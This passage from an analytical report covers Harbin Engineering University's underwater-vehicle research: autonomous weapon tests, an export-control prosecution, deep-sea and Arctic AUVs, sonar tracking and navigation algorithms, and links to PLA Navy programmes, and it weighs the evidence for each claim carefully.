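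Chen's account rules out remote control. It fits a pre-programmed sequence with an automatic recognition step, because the vehicle followed a set route and the attack was triggered by a particular kind of sound, which the researchers had put in the water. Chen mentions no friendly submarine, fishing boat or decoy that the vehicle had to reject, and no run without a target to test whether it would hold fire. The test therefore provides little evidence that the vehicle could choose a target. In 2015 Pang and Jiu still described AUV intelligence as "script-type" (脚本式) and set adaptive intelligence as a future goal.

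A wrong choice is a serious risk when enemy submarines are rare. If one of 1,000 sounds came from an enemy submarine and the software classified each sound with 99% accuracy, it would probably flag the submarine, but also about ten harmless sounds, so roughly ten in every eleven alarms would be false. One successful attack on one artificial target can't measure this error rate. After the 2021 disclosure, CSET judged that the recognition systems on modern AUVs were not robust enough to detect underwater targets reliably, let alone fight them.

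A weapon can fire without human approval even if its decision-making is crude. The War Zone compared the Chinese vehicle with Hammerhead, an American mine then in development that would wait for months, recognise a target by sonar and release a torpedo. The Chinese vehicle would also be able to move around and search.

Officers at the PLA Navy's Submarine Academy have since written about this problem in more detail. In *Demand and Method Discussions for Intelligent Decisions of Torpedo Attacking*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways of controlling weapons on a UUV. In semi-autonomous mode a commander can step in during the launch, while in autonomous mode the machine carries out the launch and the commander only monitors it. They consider human control very limited in both modes compared with a crewed submarine. They say that giving authority to an autonomous weapon is an extremely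 serious matter, and they treat the accuracy and trustworthiness of the weapon's decisions as an unsolved engineering problem. In Chen's account of the 2010 test, nobody stepped in, but he does not report whether anyone was monitoring or could have stopped the shot.

### Parts from Florida

During these trials, HEU was also buying American parts through Amin Yu, a woman in Orlando, Florida. In 2016, she pleaded guilty to acting as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the US attorney general and to conspiring to launder money internationally.

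The U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Woman Pleads Guilty to Acting as Illegal Agent of Foreign Government* summarises what Yu admitted. From at least 2002 until February 2014, she obtained systems and components from US companies at the direction of people working for HEU. She exported them illegally to China, where her contacts used them to develop UUVs, ROVs and AUVs for HEU and other state-controlled bodies. She sometimes failed to file the electronic export information that US law required for the shipments, and in other cases she stated values far below the real ones and gave false information about who would use the goods.

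The two charges carried maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years. The judge gave her 21 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Woman Sentenced to Prison for Acting as an Illegal Agent*.

Prosecutors made more detailed allegations in an 18-count indictment, unsealed on 21 April 2016 and described by Defense News. Yu had once managed a laboratory in HEU's marine control equipment division. Prosecutors alleged that she bought equipment for both HEU and the PLA Navy through two companies she owned, first in Ohio and then in Florida. The Justice Department did not mention the Navy in its summaries of her plea. Prosecutors also described five co-conspirators, most of whom had worked for HEU at some point. One was a professor who had become chief technology expert of a national UUV project in 2002.

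The indictment listed these parts:

- acoustic locator devices, including a "pinger", which sends out regular pulses of sound so that others can find it
- underwater cables and connectors
- small computers for mission control, motion control and video guidance
- multiplexers, which combine several digital signals on one optical fibre
- sensors for pressure, temperature and conductivity (a measure of how salty the water is)
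- control sticks and button strips

None of these is a weapon, and many ocean scientists use similar equipment. The control sticks and multiplexers suit an ROV on a cable, while the mission computers could guide an AUV. The dates overlap with HEU's trials of 2003–05 and 2009–11, but no part is linked to a particular vehicle in the plea or the indictment, as reported. The case is good evidence that HEU wanted foreign components for more than a decade, but it does not show whether HEU could have managed without them.

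HEU also had open contacts with American underwater robotics in those years. From 2011 it sent students to RoboSub, an annual contest for student-built AUVs sponsored by the US Navy's research office and held at a Navy facility in San Diego.

### The Entity List and other restrictions

The United States had previously prosecuted one buyer, but on 5 June 2020 it restricted exports to the whole university. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) that HEU had acquired and tried to acquire US-origin items "in support of programs for the People's Liberation Army". The bureau did not name a programme or mention Yu. It was more specific about the neighbouring Harbin Institute of Technology, which it accused of seeking American technology for missiles.

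Anyone sending HEU an item covered by US export regulations now needs a licence, even for goods that would normally need none. This applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers within China. Officials review applications with a presumption of denial, and the usual exemptions from licensing are not available. A committee of officials from several departments can add an organisation to the restricted list by majority vote, but removing one requires a unanimous vote.

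The listing soon cut both Harbin universities off from products including MATLAB, an American program that engineers use for calculation and simulation. CCAS's *CHINA-US*, an Indian digest of a South China Morning Post report from 12 June 2020, also says that a Harbin Institute of Technology spokesman called it unclear how many students and subjects the ban would affect. His remark shows little about the damage at HEU. Engineers can replace many of MATLAB's functions with free software, but they have to rewrite and recheck their existing models.

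On 29 May 2020 President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student or exchange visas if they had ties to organisations supporting China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. The proclamation named no universities, but HEU was an obvious candidate for the restrictions because of its defence laboratories.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (2024) lists HEU, the Shenyang Institute of Automation and the PLA Navy's Submarine Academy. Canada's federal research funders reject a university's application if the project would advance a sensitive technology and anyone working on it is affiliated with, or supported by, a listed organisation. Both conditions must apply, so the policy does not ban all research with HEU. Japan includes HEU on its list of end users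 that call for care in exports, and the university also appears in a dataset of organisations that acts of Congress exclude from US government procurement, according to OpenSanctions.

The Yu case suggests that a licence requirement does not stop a buyer who is willing to lie, since she was already breaking the law by giving false information about the end user. The requirement does give an honest supplier a reason to ask who the real customer is, and to refuse an order placed openly by HEU. HEU has continued to develop vehicles since the listing, and in July 2023 its marine vehicle team named polar submersibles and fast uncrewed boats among its work of the previous five years. HEU does not disclose how many foreign parts those vehicles contain or what it cost to replace the ones it could no longer buy.

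## Autonomy and AI research since 2018

Radio hardly works underwater, so a submerged craft usually communicates by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second. A message over 3 km takes two seconds to arrive, and the reply takes another two. Even if the operator answers instantly, a target moving at 10 m/s covers 40 m during the exchange. Sound also carries far less data than radio, so a distant ship cannot receive smooth video from the vehicle. For a navy, every transmission may also reveal the craft's presence. A cable avoids these problems but limits the vehicle's range.

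Satellite navigation doesn't work underwater. In the Chinese review *Research Status and Development Trends of Deep-sea Unmanned Equipment Control System*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) treat navigation, communication and energy supply as the key technologies for deep-sea craft. They expect AI and cooperation between vehicles to play a growing part. HEU works on most of these areas, but the published evidence is much better for some of its projects than for others.

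### Wukong and the deepest dives

In 2018 HEU's AUV team decided to build a vehicle that could reach the bottom of any ocean. They named it Wukong (悟空), after the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*. Zhu Hong and Li Yingchao (2026) told the vehicle's story in the Science and Technology Daily newspaper article *深海“悟空”背后有群“自讨苦吃”的科研人*, based largely on interviews with the team.

At a depth of 11 km, water presses on each square centimetre with the weight of more than a tonne. Engineers usually protect the electronics with titanium-alloy hulls, but each would have cost several hundred thousand yuan and used up too much of the vehicle's buoyancy. Cao Jian, an associate professor, suggested high-borosilicate glass, a material used in fireproof windows. Glass breaks easily when bent or stretched, but it is very strong under even compression, which a sphere provides. The team pressurised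 glass spheres to full-depth levels ten times in a test chamber, and none broke. The spheres cost less than a sixth as much as conventional hulls and weighed less than half as much.

Wukong uses four of these glass spheres as its main pressure hulls. Zhu and Li call this the first such use of the glass in a full-depth AUV. The claim applies only to this use, because oceanographers have long used glass spheres as deep-sea floats and instrument housings.

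In 2021 only four team members took Wukong to the western Pacific, and they had to launch, monitor and recover it themselves. One night, in rough seas, they tested whether it could operate without support. The mother ship moved 11 km away, stopped monitoring the vehicle and sent it no commands. With Wukong at the bottom, the straight-line distance would have been about 15 km, which a sound signal takes ten seconds to travel each way. Hours later the team saw a glow on the water from lights the vehicle had switched on itself, and Cao went out in a small boat to hook it up. Wukong made four dives to around 10,000 m or more on that expedition. The deepest, at 10,896 m, was then a world record for an AUV.

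The night run is good evidence that Wukong could dive, carry out a mission and return without help. It is weaker evidence that the vehicle could make good decisions, since Zhu and Li do not describe what it had to decide at the bottom, and a trench floor has no traffic or opponents to respond to.

An AUV can sink under a weight and drop it to surface, even if its motors fail. Another HEU group has built electromagnetic and purely mechanical release devices for more than ten kinds of vehicle, including Wukong and the Smart Water series. Harbin Engineering University's *Underwater Robotics Operation Technology* (2023) reports more than 150 sea trials without a failed release. If each trial is one independent attempt, the true failure rate is probably below 2%. The group also lists payload delivery as a use for the devices.

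### Under the Arctic ice

HEU's Xinghai 1000 AUV worked under Arctic sea ice near the Chukchi Sea in 2023. An AUV under ice can't surface for a satellite fix, and a small boat can't reach it if something goes wrong. The Xinghai 1000 explored 7,000 square metres, about the area of a football pitch, according to China Daily's *Autonomous vehicle explores Arctic sea ice* (2023). Harbin Engineering University's *HEU "Xinghai 1000" Polar AUV Explores the Arctic Ocean* (2023) calls the expedition China's first to gather comprehensive data on the shape of the ice from below.

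The Wukong 6000, a sister vehicle that can dive beyond 6,000 m, followed aboard a Sun Yat-sen University research ship, though accounts of the year conflict. In June 2026 Zhu and Li wrote that it had made China's first uncrewed under-ice observation run "last year", but further down they dated the voyage to 2024. The vehicle probably went in both years. Harbin Engineering University's *“Wukong” Successfully Completes 2025 Arctic Ocean Scientific Expedition* (2025) reports that it finished a mission on 28 September 2025 and includes a photograph of the "2024 voyage team" posing with it. The ship made an Arctic voyage from 26 July to 7 October 2024, according to Arctic Portal's *Successful Completion of Zhong Shan Da Xue Ji Di's 2024 Arctic Voyage*. The Xinghai 1000 had been under the ice before either voyage, so Zhu and Li's "first" needs a narrower definition than they give.

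### Following small targets with sonar

In 2026, HEU's journal published Xu Shuo, Yin Xuefeng and colleagues' *Forward-looking-sonar-based recognition and tracking method for small targets in UUV formation operations*, which tested AI on several UUVs in the water. All six researchers list addresses at HEU's marine vehicle laboratory, and one, Hu Qingyu, also lists CSSC's 710 Institute in Wuhan.

Forward-looking sonar sends out pulses of sound and turns the echoes into a picture of the water ahead. In Xu's system, a small, fast neural network detects objects in each picture. A Kalman filter then tracks each object from one picture to the next. It predicts the object's position and combines the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more certain.

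Suppose the filter predicts that a diver is 50 m away, with a typical error of 2 m, and the sonar measures 53 m, with a typical error of 1 m. The weight on the new measurement is

2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

so the new estimate is 50 + 0.8 × 3 = 52.4 m. When there are several objects, the software also has to decide which echo belongs to which track, and Xu and colleagues do this in three stages. They change the tracking strategy with the target's distance. To avoid collisions they use an artificial potential field, a method that treats the goal as pulling on the vehicle and obstacles as pushing it away.

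The researchers tested the system in a reservoir, using a formation of UUVs and targets that included mock frogmen, other UUVs and dummy mines. It recognised targets with a success rate above 90% during tracking and obstacle avoidance. That is a respectable result from real hardware, but a reservoir is much calmer than the sea, and the recognition rate doesn't count false alarms. A 90% rate would also be worrying in a minefield, since the system would miss an average of two mines in every 20.

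The choice of targets and the co-author from the state shipbuilder suggest that the research was meant for harbour defence and mine clearance, although the grants came from civilian sources, the National Natural Science Foundation and a provincial programme for postdoctoral researchers.

### Finding a position from the seabed

Terrain matching lets an AUV correct the errors that build up when it navigates by compass and speed. The vehicle measures the depth of the seabed along its path, and software searches a stored map for the stretch that best fits these measurements. One common measure of fit is the sum of the squared differences between the measured and mapped depths.

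For example, suppose the vehicle measures depths of 102, 105 and 111 m. One possible track on the map has depths of 100, 104 and 110 m, so the squared differences add up to 2² + 1² + 1² = 6. Another has depths of 103, 105 and 112 m, which gives 1² + 0² + 1² = 2, so the software selects it. A real system needs many more measurements and a good map. It also needs an uneven seabed, because on a flat plain every track fits about equally well.

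Harbin Engineering University lists terrain matching over long missions among the innovations of the Xinghai team, the group behind its marine vehicle laboratory. The university gives no distance, map resolution or position error for the method, so outsiders can't tell how well it works.

### Learning to avoid obstacles

*Three-Dimensional Autonomous Navigation of Unmanned Underwater Vehicle Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025) reports many numerical results, all from simulation. Researchers at HEU's intelligent systems college and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Fujian carried out the study jointly.

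The researchers first plan a whole route over a map of the seabed. They search for it with particle swarm optimisation, which starts with many candidate routes and repeatedly shifts them towards the best ones so far. The search accounts for how much the vehicle would have to turn and pitch.

Obstacles that move, or that are missing from the map, need a quicker response. The researchers modelled a commercial sonar with a range of 120 m and a 130-degree field of view. At 8 knots, the simulated vehicle's top speed, it would cross that range in about 29 seconds. The software reduces the sonar's 512 beams to 13 distances, one for each 10-degree sector, and uses reinforcement learning to decide how to steer. This means learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. One neural network, the actor, chooses the movement. Another, the critic, estimates the total reward that will follow. After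 each move the software calculates the critic's error:

δ = r + γQ′ − Q

Here r is the reward for the move, Q is the critic's estimate before it, Q′ is the estimate for the next move, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If r = 1, γ = 0.9, Q = 8 and Q′ = 10, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 2. The move turned out better than estimated, so the software raises the estimate. It then adjusts the actor towards movements with high estimates. The researchers also changed how the software chooses which past experiences to reuse, so that it makes better use of the informative ones.

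A separate guidance rule keeps the vehicle on its route in a current. If a vehicle travels at 2 m/s and the current pushes it sideways at 0.5 m/s, its actual path is about 14 degrees off its heading. The rule estimates this angle as it changes and adjusts the heading to compensate.

Compared with baseline algorithms, the method shortened routes by 5.96% and cut planning time by 82.9%. Its success rate was up to 11% higher than that of two standard learning methods. But the simulated current changed smoothly with a little random noise, and the vehicle model was simplified. Software that learns in a simulator can come to depend on the simulator's quirks, so the algorithm is promising but still needs a sea trial.

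### Controlling a group

Several underwater vehicles can search an area faster than one, but they have to share a very poor communication channel. If ten UUVs take turns to transmit for one second each, each vehicle receives a message from a given neighbour only once every ten seconds. A neighbour travelling at 2 m/s moves 20 m between messages. Coordinating USVs is much easier, because a radio signal crosses 3 km in ten microseconds and each boat can get its position from satellites.

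The reservoir trial by Xu and colleagues is the best recent evidence of HEU's work on UUV groups, though its 90% figure measures recognition rather than how well the vehicles kept formation. For USVs, HEU credits the Xinghai team with the "fully autonomous game" of boat clusters. The phrase probably refers to groups of boats that manoeuvre against each other, but HEU does not give the number of boats or the results.

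Another Chinese university holds the record for the most AUVs running at once. On 29 August 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University and a company in Xi'an ran 116 small AUVs together, according to 马 (2026), in *116艘水下自主航行器同时航行创下吉尼斯世界新纪录*. The vehicles used cameras to keep formation and covered more than 500 m in 34 minutes in the university's outdoor swimming pool, where the water is presumably clear and still. Cameras would be much less useful in a muddy coastal sea.

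### CEORION and the deep-sea robotics institute

HEU and the company Shihang Intelligent opened a deep-sea robotics institute on 27 November 2026. At the ceremony, Shihang presented CEORION (沧穹), a large AI model for marine robots. China News Service's *哈尔滨工程大学深海机器人研究院成立* (2026) calls it the world's first general-purpose base model for the ocean. TMTPost's *中国首个深海机器人研究院成立* (2026) attributes that description to Shihang and says the company developed the model itself. Neither outlet credits HEU with building it.

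CEORION combines data from cameras, sonar, pressure sensors and other instruments in a single neural network. The network interprets an instruction, models the surroundings and produces the robot's movements. Older robots typically need separate programs for these steps, or a person at the controls.

Shihang had released the CEORION model before November, on 25 April, according to 财经网's *世航智能完成超10亿元A轮融资，创全球海洋机器人领域单轮融资规模纪录* (2026), a promotional text about the company's latest funding round of more than 1 billion yuan. The text puts CEORION's success rate above 90% in simulated tasks and its ability to adapt to unfamiliar waters and robots above 70%, and reports 80% fewer collisions in the company's tests. Even with a 90% success rate for each step, a repair with five independent steps would succeed only 59% of the time.

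Shihang also says it trained the model on data from roughly a million hours of commercial work, which would be a real advantage if the data are good. It already sells robots for cleaning ships, inspecting the seabed and underwater security. So the model may well be useful, but "world first" is the company's own label, and none of its figures comes from an outside test.

The institute is closely connected to HEU through its leaders. Its director, Shihang's founder Chen Xiaobo, studied at HEU and is now a distinguished professor there. The executive director, Chen Yunsai, co-wrote the report on teaching reforms at HEU's Qingdao base with 秦 and colleagues. The promotional text credits Chen Xiaobo with a first prize for *national* scientific progress at 28, but Yangtse Evening Post's *中国首个深海机器人研究院成立，陈晓博任院长* (2026) calls it a first prize for *defence* scientific progress. If the newspaper is right,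 he had done defence research before the company became known for civilian robots.

### Military sponsors and civilian customers

The Xinghai team led the development of Wukong. Harbin Engineering University says the team's funders include the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission and Equipment Development Department, along with the science ministry, MIIT and the National Natural Science Foundation. The university says the group that built the release devices has focused on supporting "naval weapons and equipment" as well as ocean development.

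Xu Jian, a professor at the Qingdao base, has even closer military ties. Harbin Engineering University's *Xu Jian* (2021) describes him as deputy director of a workstation for "underwater intelligent technology" under the military commission's science body. He led a Navy research project and another on "frontier disruptive technology" for the same commission. His subjects include autonomous control and swarm intelligence, so in his case the military is paying for autonomy research itself, not only for hulls or batteries.

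The Submarine Academy paper on torpedo decisions clearly shows the Navy's interest in such work. Ma and colleagues, none of whom works at HEU, argue in it that an armed UUV must make its attack decisions on board, and that copying the methods of a crewed submarine would waste the UUV's potential. Christopher Sharman, who directs the institute that translated the paper for the US Naval War College, notes that it discusses reconnaissance swarms, long patrols and ambushes near chokepoints.

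In 2023, Ma and colleagues considered machine learning fairly mature at recognising patterns but not ready for engineering use in logical reasoning. AI reasoning has improved greatly since, although a UUV still has to run its software on limited power. They proposed combining learning with combat simulation and conventional optimisation, starting with narrow problems such as recognising a tactical situation or choosing an attack position. HEU's research on recognition and route planning could contribute to this, but the overlap alone doesn't show that the Navy uses the research.

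Much the same technology has civilian uses. In 2025 an HEU team under Li Ye, who also leads the Wukong team, completed sea trials of Haiwei, a system that monitors the laying of deepwater pipelines. It links an 18-metre USV with an underwater robot that can work at a depth of 1,500 m. Harbin Engineering University's *Research Team from College of Shipbuilding Engineering Powers China's Self-Reliant “Haiwei”* (2025) includes a picture of staff operating the system remotely from a control room, so people were still involved in running it.

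Another group works on offshore energy as well as rescue equipment for the Navy. One of its pipe connectors went into service at a field in the South China Sea in 2022, according to Harbin Engineering University's (HEU) *The Team of Underwater Operation Technology and Equipment* (2023). HEU showed a water rescue robot and other products at an exhibition in October 2025, according to its *29 Scientific and Technological Achievements from HEU Make Their Debut* (2025).

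### The HSU001

The best candidate for a naval system from HEU is the HSU001, the large UUV that China showed in its military parade on 1 October 2019. HEU calls it Professor Xu Jian's "landmark achievement" and credits him with delivering several types of uncrewed underwater equipment to the state. This is much stronger evidence of a link than a shared research topic, because the university itself connects Xu with the vehicle, but it does not specify his role. Xu's listed projects include one as chief designer of a "national model" and another as deputy chief designer, and either could be the HSU001.

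Whether the vehicle is in regular service is less certain. Asia Times' *China embraces UUVs in undersea warfare* (2020), drawing on the analyst Lyle Goldstein, describes the parade as a sign that the Navy was fielding its first large UUV. The defence publisher Janes shows two on display, but a parade can include prototypes. Covert Shores (2019) identified thrusters at both ends and what appeared to be mounting points on either side of the hull. These mounting points could carry sensors or weapons. Photographs of the exterior can't show how autonomous the vehicle is.
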